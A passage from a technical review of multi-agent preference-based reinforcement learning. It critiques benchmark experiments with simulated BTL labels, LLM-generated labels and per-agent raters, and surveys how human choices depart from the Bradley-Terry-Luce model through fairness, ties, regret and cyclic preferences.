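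A program then draws noisy BTL labels for pairs of plays, with a steepness of 5. The appendix says the steepness multiplies the "standardized reward". If it multiplies the gap between two standardised returns, the better of two plays one standard deviation apart gets 99.3% of the labels. Many random pairs are closer than that, so about 92% of all labels would agree with the score if returns were normally distributed. If the steepness instead multiplied the standardised rewards at each step before the program summed them, the gaps would usually be larger and the labels would agree with the score even more often.

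Standardising could also make the labels unrealistically informative when all the plays are good. Expert teams tend to get similar scores, so one standard deviation may be only a few points. If the program standardises returns within each dataset, the slightly better expert play still gets 99.3% of the labels, though a person might well call the two plays a tie.

Next, a neural network fits a reward for each agent at each step, using the BTL likelihood and the smoothing penalty on sudden changes in reward. A second network learns to imitate the recorded play. It estimates π_b(s, a), the probability that the recorded teams would take joint action a in state s. The policy then trains on

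r_std(s, a) + β ln π_b(s, a),

where r_std is the sum of the agents' standardised predicted rewards. The second term penalises leaving the data. It is zero for an action that the recorded teams always take and falls to a floor of −10 for rare ones. The weight β is 1 in Spread and Reference and 10 in Tag and Overcooked. The training method is a value decomposition network (VDN), which estimates the team's future reward as a sum of one estimate per agent.

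The table gives the four mixtures and the environment score that the trained teams reached in two of the games.

| Mixture | Experts | Experts with one rookie | Rookies | Random | Return in Spread | Return in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | −21.16 | 238.89 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 50% | 25% | 0% | 25% | −21.03 | 221.80 |
| Mix-Expert | 75% | 0% | 0% | 25% | −20.98 | 35.26 |
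| Pure-Expert | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | −21.01 | 3.36 |

In Spread, the mixture made no visible difference: the four averages are within 0.2 of each other, and each has a margin of about 0.5. In Overcooked, the same change of mixture cut the team's score from about 239 points to almost nothing. Replacing a third of the expert plays in Mix-Expert with plays that include one rookie raised the return from 35 to 222. Zhang and colleagues count this as support for unilateral coverage. The return of 35 has a margin of 55, so a few runs probably did well while most scored little.

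The game Reference falls in between. Three of the mixtures gave returns of about −18.8, and the expert-only mixture gave −28.97. In Tag, which needs precise movement, the share of expert play mattered more than variety.

### High returns with a poor match to the score

It would be natural to read 239 points in Overcooked as a sign that the reward model had recovered the score. Zhang and colleagues measured this separately, as the mean squared error between predicted and true rewards at each step, with both standardised. For two standardised quantities the error equals 2 − 2ρ, where ρ is their correlation. An error of 0 means perfect agreement and an error of 2 means no correlation at all. Converting the published errors gives these correlations:

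| Mixture | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified | 0.78 | 0.27 | 0.41 | −0.02 |
| Mix-Unilateral | 0.68 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.01 |
| Mix-Expert | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.46 | −0.09 |
| Pure-Expert | 0.66 | 0.26 | −0.17 | 0.14 |

In Overcooked, the reward used to train the best team had essentially no step-by-step correlation with the score, while the expert-only reward had the highest correlation of the four and produced the worst team. The four correlations aren't strictly comparable if each reward model was tested on its own mixture, but there is still little sign that a reward more closely correlated with the score produced a better team.

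In its defence, the paper gives the example of rewarding cooking instead of serving, which gives whole plays nearly the right totals but would have a squared error of 2. This is a fair objection to the measure. However, a reward unrelated to the game would also have an error of about 2, so the step-by-step figures can't distinguish a harmless shift in timing from a complete failure.

A test on whole plays could correlate predicted and true returns on plays held back from training, or count how many held-back labels the reward predicts. The closest published figures measure how well the models fit the labels in the three short games. The average loss (minus the log of the probability the model gave each label) was 0.36 in Spread, 0.39 in Reference and 0.48 in Tag. Guessing 50% every time would give 0.69, so these models learned something about which plays were better. There is no such figure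 for Overcooked, where it would matter most.

Even in the short games, a better fit to the labels doesn't always come with higher returns. Turning the smoothing off improved the fit slightly, from 0.361 to 0.350 in Spread and from 0.393 to 0.358 in Reference, but returns fell from −21.16 to −22.21 in Spread and from −18.89 to −21.86 in Reference. The smoothed reward may have trained teams better because steady feedback is easier to learn from. These results also mean that a higher return isn't evidence of a more accurate reward.

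### Is the team following the reward or copying the data?

The penalty for leaving the data offers another explanation for the good results. Zhang and colleagues varied its weight while keeping the diversified mixture:

| Weight β | Spread | Tag | Reference | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −22.56 | 4.11 | −19.69 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | −22.03 | 4.25 | −19.37 | 0.00 |
| 1 | −20.82 | 10.96 | −18.89 | 149.53 |
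| 10 | −20.46 | 28.88 | −18.33 | 238.89 |
| 100 | −20.35 | 29.53 | −18.54 | 240.00 |

The Overcooked team never scored without the penalty, but it scored 240 in all ten runs with β at 100. The penalty has little effect in Spread and Reference, where the learned reward has the highest correlations with the score, and a very large effect in Tag and Overcooked, where the correlations are lowest. Four games are too few to prove anything, but this is the pattern to expect if the recorded plays guide the agents where the learned reward can't.

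The size of the penalty makes this plausible. With β at 10, the penalty is about 1 for a joint action that the recorded teams take 90% of the time, about 7 for one they take half the time, and the full 10 for any they take less than 37% of the time. A standardised reward is usually within one or two units of zero for each agent, so the penalty easily outweighs it at a single step. With β at 100, any action that the recorded teams take less than about 90% of the time gets the full penalty of 10, and the learned reward mostly affects the choice between actions that were already near-certain.

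Copying can't fully explain the results, though, because expert-only data produced the worst team with the penalty switched on. If copying were the full explanation, that data should have produced the best team, since it contains no bad play to copy.

One explanation is that the reward model needs bad plays to learn from. Comparing two expert plays reveals little about what makes play good, because both teams do nearly everything right. This seems to have happened in Reference, where the model trained only on expert plays gave almost uninformative rewards and the return collapsed.

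But expert-only data also cause problems unrelated to the reward. If a trained cook drifts slightly off the experts' routine into a position they never visited, the data contain no example of how to recover. Plays that pair an expert with a rookie contain such examples, because the expert has to work around a clumsy partner. Adding them could help even if the learned reward were useless. Expert-only data also give the policy few examples of penalised actions if training applies the penalty only to recorded actions, as offline methods of this kind normally do. The policy may then overrate actions that nobody tried.

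Zhang and colleagues also trained teams with two other algorithms. MABCQ, which restricts the policy to actions that are likely under an imitation model, scored 239, 215, 50 and 1 in Overcooked across the four mixtures, much like VDN. MAIQL, which estimates the value of the best action differently, scored 17 on the diversified mixture and 0 on the rest. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to MAIQL needing a more accurate reward. That may be right, but then VDN and MABCQ reached 239 with a reward too inaccurate for MAIQL.

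Three extra runs on the same datasets would help show how much the learned reward affects the Overcooked returns. The first would replace the learned reward with the environment score. If expert-only data still gave a return near 3, the reward model would not be the cause of the low return. The second would use a constant reward. If the diversified mixture still gave 239, that result would not depend on the learned reward. The third would run the imitation network as the policy. The paper reports none of these runs, so its Overcooked returns are good evidence that the whole system can produce a strong team from preference labels, but weak evidence about the learned reward itself.

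### Cooperative tests of a theory about self-interest

The coverage theorem applies to general-sum games, in which players may want different things, but the tested games either have a common goal or were changed to have one. Tag was originally a contest between three pursuers and one runner, but Zhang and colleagues gave the runner a fixed, pretrained policy, which left three pursuers with the same aim. In all four games, the final training step maximises the sum of the agents' predicted rewards, and the results are reported as returns, not Nash gaps.

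This weakens the link between the experiments and the theorem. When everyone shares one reward, the team can be treated as a single agent that chooses joint actions, so data on the best joint policy are enough in theory. Adding a rookie in Overcooked therefore probably helps for a more practical reason, such as better contrast between plays or more examples of recovery. The kitchen game, in which each cook prefers to do little work, would test the theorem better. If the goal were a Nash equilibrium, a pipeline that adds up the cooks' rewards would also optimize the wrong objective in that game.

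Adding agents also reduced the benefit of preference learning. In Spread with four agents, teams trained on the Mix-Unilateral data scored −31.13 per agent, compared with −50.83 for a team acting at random. The gap shrank with each added agent, and with seven the trained team did worse than the random one, scoring −25.48 against −23.62. The labels were still simulated using the BTL formula.

### Other games and other labels

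Several other groups have trained teams from comparisons, using labels from quite different sources. In *Preference-Guided Learning for Sparse-Reward Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) present IMAP, which succeeds their offline method O-MAPL and learns while the agents play. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) adjust the behaviour of a simulated fleet of unmanned boats. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2026) present MAGPIE, a method that gives each agent its own teacher.

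| Study | Games | Source of labels | Measure of success | Human check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Spread, Tag, Reference, Overcooked | Environment score with BTL noise | Environment score; error of the learned reward | None |
| O-MAPL | StarCraft II battles | Quality of the source dataset, or an LLM | Win rate | None |
| Bui and colleagues, IMAP | StarCraft II battles; robots with joints split between agents | Final reward, or an LLM | Win rate; environment score | None |
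| Kim and colleagues | Boats defending an island | Script with fixed criteria | Success in defence; the same script | Researchers looked at sample paths |
| Mu and colleagues | Spread, Reference, Speaker-Listener, a phone production line | Handmade rule for each agent | Environment score | Researchers looked at sample behaviour |

Only the first study drew its labels from the BTL model. The scripts and rules in the others always prefer the option with the higher score or the better category. According to the theory, such comparisons don't determine how much better one option is than another, yet the trained teams still did well. Good benchmark results evidently don't require the BTL model to be true, so they can't be used as evidence that it is.

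### When a language model does the judging

O-MAPL labels StarCraft II battles in two ways: with a rule based on dataset quality, which ignores the individual plays, and with an LLM that reads a description of both plays. A difference in results could therefore come from the extra information given to the LLM rather than from any similarity between its judgement and a person's.

The same problem affects IMAP. Bui and colleagues directly compared its rule-based and LLM versions. Agents get a reward of +1 for winning a battle and −1 for losing it, and nothing before the end. The rule-based version labels wins as preferred to losses. The LLM version gets its labels from Qwen-4B, which is small enough to run locally during training. The table shows win rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

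| Race and team sizes | Rule | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Protoss, 5 against 5 | 44.0 | 48.3 |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 33.6 | 37.8 |
| Protoss, 10 against 11 | 23.1 | 25.2 |
| Terran, 5 against 5 | 46.8 | 55.5 |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 38.2 | 38.1 |
| Terran, 10 against 11 | 19.7 | 26.3 |
| Zerg, 5 against 5 | 42.1 | 43.8 |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 27.8 | 29.8 |
| Zerg, 10 against 11 | 17.2 | 18.4 |

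The LLM labels did better in eight of the nine settings, by 3.4 points on average. Most of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs, typically 2 to 5 points, but their direction is fairly consistent.

Bui and colleagues attribute the gain to richer judgement, suggesting that an LLM can recognise good formation, focused fire and coordinated movement, which a win or loss doesn't reveal. But the sample prompt in their appendix lists each unit's final health, the number of deaths on each side and the length of the battle. It describes none of those behaviours, and an LLM can't judge a formation from these numbers.

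The prompt also includes instructions to prefer battles in which allies keep their health and enemies lose theirs, and to prefer the shorter battle in close cases. In the sample pair, one team killed five enemies and kept two of its own units alive, while the other killed four and lost everyone. Anyone following the instructions would pick the first, and a one-line formula would produce the same label.

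A simpler explanation for the gain is that win-or-loss labels leave many pairs tied. If a team wins a quarter of its battles, 62.5% of random pairs are ties, with two wins or two losses. If it wins one battle in twenty, as may happen early in training, more than 90% are ties. The LLM can rank two defeats by how close they were. A script that compared remaining health could do this too, and running one would show how much the LLM adds.

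Bui and colleagues compared Qwen-4B with two versions of Gemma and found that the more capable models gave higher win rates. The more capable models may have judged better, or the weaker ones may have made more mistakes in following the instructions. Nobody compared the models' answers with a person's.

The choice of algorithm affected win rates more than the choice of labels did, so win rate is only a rough measure of label quality. The baseline SL-MAPPO fits an explicit reward with the BTL formula and then trains on it, much as Christiano and colleagues did. It won 27.0% of the five-a-side Protoss battles, compared with 44.0% for rule-based IMAP. Over the nine settings, the average gap between these two methods was about 10 percentage points, three times the gap between the two kinds of label.

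### Judging one agent at a time

Kim and colleagues compare agents within the same play instead of comparing two plays. In their game, five boats defend an island against five attackers that head straight for it. After a play, an evaluator marks each defender as good or poor. Every good defender counts as preferred to every poor one, so a play with three good defenders and two poor ones gives six comparisons. A play gives no comparisons if all five defenders get the same mark.

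In this study, a script written by ChatGPT judges the plays by one of three fixed criteria: whether a boat stays inside a set circle, whether it avoids dangerously crossing another boat's path, or whether each defender takes on its own attacker. The study describes its evaluator as an LLM, but the labels are simulated because the LLM never judges a play itself. The criteria differ from the game's own score, so the study is a useful test of whether a reward can capture something that the score leaves out.

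Bradley-Terry-Luce preference learning can, to some extent, recover a reward that matches human judgement in multi-agent games. For the path-crossing criterion, the learned reward predicted the script's preferences 99.3% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a reward learned from whole-team labels. Kim and colleagues then trained the boats further on the original reward plus the learned one. The share of behaviour that satisfied the criterion rose from 38.6% to 45.0%, and successful defences rose from 85.3% to 89.5%. Results for the other two criteria improved by 5 and 8 points.

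So a reward that predicted almost every label changed the behaviour only modestly, partly because the boats were still training on the original task too. But raising the learned reward's weight to 25 or more reduced successful defences to zero for both criteria shown in the study. For the circle criterion, the boats satisfied the script more and more while failing to protect the island. For the criterion of one defender per attacker, even the script's own measure rose at first and then fell.

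Kim and colleagues explain the difference by how each criterion relates to the task. Staying in the circle has a weak negative correlation with defending the island (−0.22), and matching defenders to attackers has a weak positive one (0.20). Alternatively, the boats may have learned behaviour that the reward model overrated. Either way, the model's high accuracy on recorded plays didn't guarantee good behaviour from a policy trained hard on its reward.

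In the same study, changing 10% of the labels at random lowered the reward's accuracy from 99.3% to 95.0% for path-crossing and from 94.7% to 91.0% for matching attackers. These results are reassuring about careless raters but provide little evidence about raters who share a bias.

Mu and colleagues compare plays in the usual way but give each agent a separate teacher. In Speaker-Listener, for example, the speaker knows the target landmark but can only send messages, and the listener can only move. The speaker's teacher checks whether the message names the right landmark, and the listener's teacher checks how well the listener reaches the landmark named. They learn one BTL reward per agent and train the team on the sum. They collect new labels during training and rescore old experience with each updated reward.

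The resulting teams scored about as well as teams trained directly on the environment score, including in Spread with three to six agents. This is an impressive result for the algorithm, especially since offline training had trouble with larger teams. But the teachers are formulas based on much the same quantities as the score. In Spread, both measure distance to landmarks and penalise collisions. On the phone production line, both include finished work, overflowing buffers and energy use. Writing such a formula already involves much of the reward design that preference learning was supposed to avoid.

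The comparison with other preference methods favours MAGPIE. Two of the baselines, one of them a 2024 transformer-based method called MAPT, learn from a single label for the whole team. Whenever the agents' teachers disagreed, Mu and colleagues gave these baselines a random label, to imitate a person overwhelmed by a complicated play. If three teachers judged independently, they would all agree only a quarter of the time, and the rest of the team labels would be random. Real teachers in a cooperative game agree more often than that, but MAGPIE still gets information that these baselines don't. The result also depends on the assumption that a person would label the team at random in these cases, when they might sensibly weigh one agent's gain against another's loss.

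The method's guarantee also does not cover the games in which the choice of rater matters most. It holds only if, when one agent improves by its own teacher's standard, the others don't lose more than it gains. In the kitchen game, however, a cook who stops helping gains 0.5 points and the partner loses 2.5.

### Using the same score twice

In most of these experiments, the environment score generates the labels used to learn a reward, then grades the policy trained on that reward. Kim and colleagues do the same with a script in place of the score. A good grade shows that the labels preserved information about the score, but not that the score matches human judgement.

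Suppose one team of two cooks earns 5 points, 4 by one cook and 1 by the other, while a second team earns 4 points, 2 by each. If a benchmark uses total points both to label preferences and to grade algorithms, the first team ranks higher. A spectator who subtracts a point for every point of difference between the cooks would give the first team 2 and the second team 4. A better algorithm would learn a stronger preference for the first team and get a higher grade, and the experiment would not reveal that the spectator disagrees.

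LLM labels make the evaluation slightly less circular, because the labels and the evaluation metric come from different sources. In IMAP, the LLM labels are based on health and deaths, while the metric is the win rate. But the two are closely related by design, and the win rate still measures success as the game defines it.

Simulated labels are useful because they help researchers find out why training failed. If a team of agents trained on human labels plays badly, the raters may have been inconsistent, the BTL model wrong, the data too narrow, or the policy training unstable. When the labels come from a known reward, researchers can check these causes separately. They can replace the learned reward with the true one, add a known amount of noise, or remove one kind of play from the data.

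Failures with simulated raters are especially informative because these raters follow a simple formula and never get tired, which makes them about as easy to learn from as raters can be. A method that still scores 3 in Overcooked, or does worse than random play in Spread with seven agents, is unlikely to do well with human labels.

Researchers could also do more with simulated labels. A program can label plays by any rule, including one that takes fairness into account, gets less reliable in long plays or judges mainly by the ending. Researchers could generate labels this way, fit the usual BTL reward and measure how far it is from the reward they started with. The noise test with the boats is a mild example, since its errors are random and rare. Harder tests would show which departures from the BTL model distort the learned reward most, provided researchers know which departures people actually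 make.

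## How human choices depart from the model

A reward fitted to human labels can fail to match the environment score for different reasons. The raters may value something that the game doesn't score, such as fairness. Their mistakes may not follow the pattern that the BTL formula assumes. Or it may be impossible to explain their choices by giving each play a single score.

Only the last two misspecify the BTL model itself, because a rater who cares about fairness can still choose exactly as its formula predicts. The guarantees for corrupted labels help only if departures from the formula are rare.

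### Caring about more than points

Suppose two players finish one play with 10 and 2 points, and another play with 6 each. Both plays total 12, so a label based on the team's return favours each with probability 0.5. A spectator who subtracts half the gap between the players from the total values the first play at 12 − 4 = 8 and the second at 12. Under the BTL formula, the probability that this spectator prefers the equal split is σ(4), or about 0.98.

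Whether a reward model can learn this preference depends on its inputs. Suppose two cooks each choose the left or right station. If they choose the same station, they earn 6 each. If they choose different stations, the cook on the left earns 10 and the other earns 2. A reward model whose only input is cook A's choice must give the same reward to "both left" and "A left, B right", although the spectator prefers "both left" 98% of the time.

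Adding a second model that takes only B's choice as input doesn't solve the problem. Call the two rewards f and g. The two fair plays have a total reward of f(left) + g(left) + f(right) + g(right), and so do the two unfair ones, so the fair plays can't both outscore the unfair ones. A model that takes the joint action as input can learn the preference easily.

Fairness over a whole play requires still more information. Suppose A earns 6 points in the first round and B earns 6 in the second, while in another play A earns 6 in both rounds and B earns nothing. The spectator values the first play at 12 and the second at 6. A reward calculated from each round separately includes a 6-point gap every time, so it values both plays at 6. If the model's inputs also include the running scores, it can penalise only the final gap. Richer inputs are therefore a good remedy for this kind of failure, but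 the designer has to guess in advance what raters might care about.

Economists have studied such preferences for decades, mostly by having people divide money. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, proposed that a player i who earns xᵢ while the other player earns xⱼ values the outcome at

Uᵢ = xᵢ − α · max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − β · max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0).

Here α measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1.

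Even a small β can change the equilibria of a game. In the original kitchen game, a cook who coasts while the other helps earns 3 points to the partner's 0. With β = 0.25, that outcome is worth 2.25 to the coasting cook, less than the 2.5 from helping too, so it becomes an equilibrium for both cooks to help. It is still an equilibrium for both to coast, because a cook whose partner coasts does worse by helping than by coasting.

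Later experiments showed that people don't judge an offer by its payoffs alone. *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* (Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher, 2003) used a game in which one player proposes a split of ten points and the other accepts it or leaves both with nothing. When the proposer offered 2 and kept 8, 44% of responders rejected the offer if the proposer could have split the points evenly. Only 9% rejected it if the proposer's only alternative was to keep all ten. The payoffs were identical, so responders were apparently judging what the proposer had chosen to do.

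A reward model can represent this if its inputs include the options each player had. Intentions are harder to represent in a video game. A spectator who sees one cook blocking another has to guess whether the blocking was deliberate, and a record of states and actions doesn't contain that guess.

How much people care about fairness also varies with the situation. In *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2011) had the same people play several games and found that Fehr and Schmidt's model predicted group behaviour reasonably well but individual behaviour poorly. A fairness weight estimated from one rater in one game may therefore not carry over to another game. The players in these experiments also had money at stake, and people who watch AI agents play may weigh fairness differently.

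### Errors with a different shape

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, explain the BTL formula as a model of rater error. In this model, each option has a fixed true value. A rater adds a personal error to each value and picks the option with the higher total. The difference between the two errors follows a logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian instead, the result is Thurstone's model, which is older than BTL.

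The logistic and Gaussian curves are hard to tell apart for close pairs. If both are scaled to give 75% at the same difference in return, then at a difference of 4 the logistic rater picks the better play 98.2% of the time and the Gaussian rater 99.3%. Fitting BTL to the Gaussian rater would estimate that difference as about 4.95 instead of 4. At a difference of 6, the logistic rater errs once in about 400 comparisons and the Gaussian rater once in about 8,700.

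Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model doesn't need the right noise distribution, because it only has to put the options in the right order. This argument is strong when a system picks the best of several answers from a language model, but weaker for games with chance events, where the size of the differences in reward between options determines whether a risk is worth taking, as with the hard dish.

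Ties are probably a bigger practical problem than the choice between two similar curves. People often see no difference between two plays, but the standard formula has no outcome for that. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, use a version of the model from 1967 that does:

P(τ ≻ τ′) = exp R(τ) / [exp R(τ) + θ exp R(τ′)].

The probability of a tie is what remains after subtracting the probabilities of the two possible wins from 1. With θ = 1 there are no ties and the formula is ordinary BTL. With θ = 5, raters call two equally good plays a tie two-thirds of the time.

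Suppose such raters have to choose and pick at random whenever they see a tie. With a true difference of 2 and θ = 5, they would prefer the better play 60% of the time, prefer the worse play 3% of the time and see a tie 38% of the time (the figures are rounded). Splitting the ties evenly gives the better play about 78% of the labels, so BTL fits a difference of 1.30 instead of 2.

The fitted reward shrinks small differences proportionally more than large ones, and this unevenness matters more than the shrinkage itself. A true difference of 0.5 becomes 0.28, while a difference of 6 becomes 5.05, so the larger difference goes from 12 times the smaller one to 18 times. Counting a tie as half a vote for each play, as Christiano and colleagues did, has the same effect on average, because random picks also give each play half the votes.

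The fix is to offer a tie option and fit the formula that includes ties. For old datasets without ties, Liu and colleagues subtract the expected bias during fitting. This correction relies on people picking at random when they are indifferent, but they might instead favour the first clip or the livelier one. Liu and colleagues tested their method with tie labels from language models because they couldn't find enough human data with ties.

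Raters may also give too much weight to how a play ends. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman and colleagues had people hold a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. Another trial added 30 seconds in which the water warmed slightly but stayed unpleasant. When asked which trial to repeat, 69% chose the longer one. A model that adds up discomfort over time would predict the opposite. Remembering pain differs from watching a clip, so this is only suggestive evidence about raters of games.

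If raters do overweight endings, the harm depends on how researchers cut the clips. When clips are short and cut at random, any moment of play can come last, so the overweighting acts somewhat like extra noise. But if raters watch whole games, it always falls on the final moves. A reward model could then learn to give those moves too much weight, and the trained team might neglect the middle of the game for a strong finish.

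All these problems arise because BTL has to infer the strength of a preference from how often raters make mistakes. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Metz and colleagues, 2025) adds a second source of information, such as the rater's response time. Fast answers tend to indicate strong preferences, but some people are faster than others, so the method only compares response times within a group, such as one rater's answers. In tests with simulated response times, it matched BTL's performance with 61–83% of the data. Real response times in a game would also depend on how complicated the clip was, so the signal would be noisier.

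### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

When researchers apply BTL to games, they usually assume that a clip's score is the sum of the rewards within it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) question this assumption in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* but keep the logistic curve. One of their examples has two clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is speeding towards the wall but hasn't hit it, so it has lost no points. In the second, the car escapes a certain crash with a scrape and loses a few points. The summed reward favours the first clip, though most people would probably prefer the second.

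Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour fell short of the best available decisions. Write V*(s) for the best return obtainable from state s onwards. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip is

V*(start) − [sum of rewards in the clip + V*(end)].

A clip with only optimal moves has zero regret. The car heading for the wall has high regret because its end state is so bad. When outcomes depend on chance, the general version of regret compares the expected value of each decision with that of the best one, so a gamble that was the best choice has zero regret even if it fails.

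To test the idea, Knox and colleagues recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and taught them to drive a delivery van around a grid. Ordinary steps cost $1, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. Because participants had learned the exact reward, the experiment can largely separate how people compare clips from what they value.

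Regret described people's choices better than summed reward did, but neither model described them well. The average loss on held-out choices was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, against 0.69 for guessing. The typical probability assigned to the choice a person made was therefore 0.54 under summed reward and 0.57 under regret. Among pairs of clips with the same difference in summed reward, choices also depended on how much the van's prospects had improved or worsened during each clip.

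The regret model had a similar advantage when policies were trained on the learned rewards. With about 18 to 90 preferences, it produced near-optimal driving more often than the summed-reward model, and with about 180 or more, both always did. The summed-reward model needed extra pairs to do this, which Knox and colleagues had collected specifically to improve it. Without those pairs, it did worse than driving at random.

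*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) shows that if people judge by regret but the learner assumes they judge by summed reward, the fitted function approximates the optimal advantage rather than a reward. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action in a state and negative for worse ones. A policy that picks the action with the highest advantage at every step will still play well in the same environment. But the advantage depends on what happens after each action, so it can become wrong if the environment changes.

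In a multi-agent game, what happens next depends on the other players, and so does regret. For example, a rater might watch two recordings of the kitchen game and judge A's decisions by A's own points. Both cooks coast in the first recording, while in the second A helps and B coasts.

| Rater's belief about B | A's expected points from helping | A's expected points from coasting | Probability of preferring the first recording |
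|---|---|---|---|
| B always coasts | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| B matches A's choice 90% of the time | 2.25 | 1.2 | 0.26 |

The recordings are the same, but which one the rater prefers depends on what they think B would have done. The label doesn't record that belief. A learner could assume that the partners keep to their policies, that they respond as well as they can, or that the whole team should have played its best. Each assumption gives a different V*, and a game with several equilibria may have no single V*. The van experiment avoids these problems because it has only one player.

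Regret labels would have an advantage if raters understood the game well enough to give them. In the cooking example, comparing outcomes couldn't show whether the team should attempt the hard dish. A rater who judged by regret would prefer even a failed attempt to the safe dish if attempting was the better decision, so the label would show this directly. Knox and colleagues prove that regret preferences over all possible clips identify the optimal policies, even without noise. But raters need to know the odds to judge regret, and few people watching an unfamiliar game would know them.

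Researchers can also try to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested showing raters the regret or summed reward of each clip, training them to use one of these measures, and rewording the question. The first two approaches brought choices close to the intended model. However, showing raters the correct figures requires knowing the reward the study is supposed to find. In a follow-up, people applying their training in a new domain didn't conform to one of the two models, possibly because the procedure was too tiring. Rewording the question had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

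For a game, rewording the question is still worth trying because it takes almost no effort. Asking which team made better decisions is different from asking which team got the better result, and researchers should at least know which question their raters answered.

### When no single score fits

Suppose that in the earlier cycle, raters prefer fast play to tidy, tidy to fair and fair to fast, each 70% of the time. If every pair has the same number of labels, each style wins 70% of its comparisons with one rival and 30% with the other, which is half overall. BTL still scores all three equally, because the best fit makes each style's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. The fitted model therefore predicts a 50% chance for each style in every pair, although raters prefer one of the two 70% of the time.

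Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025) point out in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* that the fit changes if some pairs are missing. The apparent winner therefore depends on which comparisons the dataset includes. Without the comparison between fair and fast play, BTL ranks fast first and fair last, and predicts that fast play beats fair play 84% of the time, while the true figure is 30%.

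Choices can also violate the BTL model without forming a cycle. Under BTL, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference in scores, so log-odds add along a chain of comparisons and odds multiply. If A beats B 73% of the time, the odds are about 2.7 to 1. If B also beats C 73% of the time, the odds of A beating C must be about 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3 to 1, which is 88%. If A were measured to beat C only 80% of the time, the order A, B, C would still hold, but the choices would contradict the model.

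This additivity test would need about 340 independent labels for each of the three pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 88% and 80%. The test also won't detect every failure. Gaussian noise would give 89% instead of 88%, a difference too small to notice. The spectator who dislikes unfairness would pass exactly because their choices follow BTL.

People sometimes choose in cycles. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Tversky offered gambles in which each successive gamble had a slightly higher chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize. Between neighbouring gambles, many participants ignored the small difference in probability and took the larger prize. Between the two ends of the series, the difference in probability was too large to ignore, and they took the better chance of winning. Tversky had selected participants who leaned this way in a preliminary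 session, so the experiment shows that cycles can occur but not how common they are.

Researchers still disagree about how to interpret such data. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, argued that most of it fits people who have a consistent ranking at any given moment but change it between trials. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2022), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate real cycles from noise and found real cycles in fewer than a fifth of the cases they could classify. These studies mostly concern simple choices such as gambles, so the rate could be higher or lower when people compare plays of a game.

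Someone who changes their ranking between trials is still a problem for BTL, even if their preferences are never cyclic at any one time. Combining their answers is like pooling answers from several people who disagree.

General preference models can represent cycles. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each option a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, option i is a point (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the log-odds that i beats j are xᵢyⱼ − yᵢxⱼ. Three points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 0.99 reproduce the 70% cycle. If every yᵢ is 1, the formula reduces to the BTL difference in scores. On the paper's test set of cyclic preferences, the model was almost perfectly accurate, while BTL did no better than guessing.

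There is then no longer a reward to maximise. One alternative is the randomised von Neumann winner described earlier. Pásztor and colleagues propose another, in which a leader picks an option and a follower then picks the option most likely to beat it. The leader does best by choosing the option least likely to lose to its strongest rival. Suppose fast play beats tidy play 65% of the time, tidy beats fair 75%, and fair beats fast 60%. The leader chooses fast play, because it loses to its strongest rival 60% of the time, compared with 65% for tidy play and 75% for fair play.

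Both groups tested their methods on language models. In a multi-agent game, every player might have cyclic preferences over joint plays, so these methods would need to combine this contest between options with the game. If real cycles are rare, a simple BTL reward with a known error may be more practical.

### Pooling raters who disagree

Cycles can also appear when every rater is consistent. Suppose a third of raters rank the styles fast, tidy, fair, another third rank them tidy, fair, fast, and the rest rank them fair, fast, tidy. Two-thirds then prefer fast to tidy, two-thirds prefer tidy to fair, and two-thirds prefer fair to fast. If each pair is compared equally often, BTL again scores the styles equally, although no rater is indifferent.

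Pooling can also produce a reward that contradicts every rater. Rawat describes a proof by Ge and colleagues (2024), which translates roughly into this cooking example. Plays differ in speed and tidiness, and the reward is a weighted sum of the two. Sixty percent of raters value speed and tidiness equally, while the other 40% dislike speed and don't care about tidiness.

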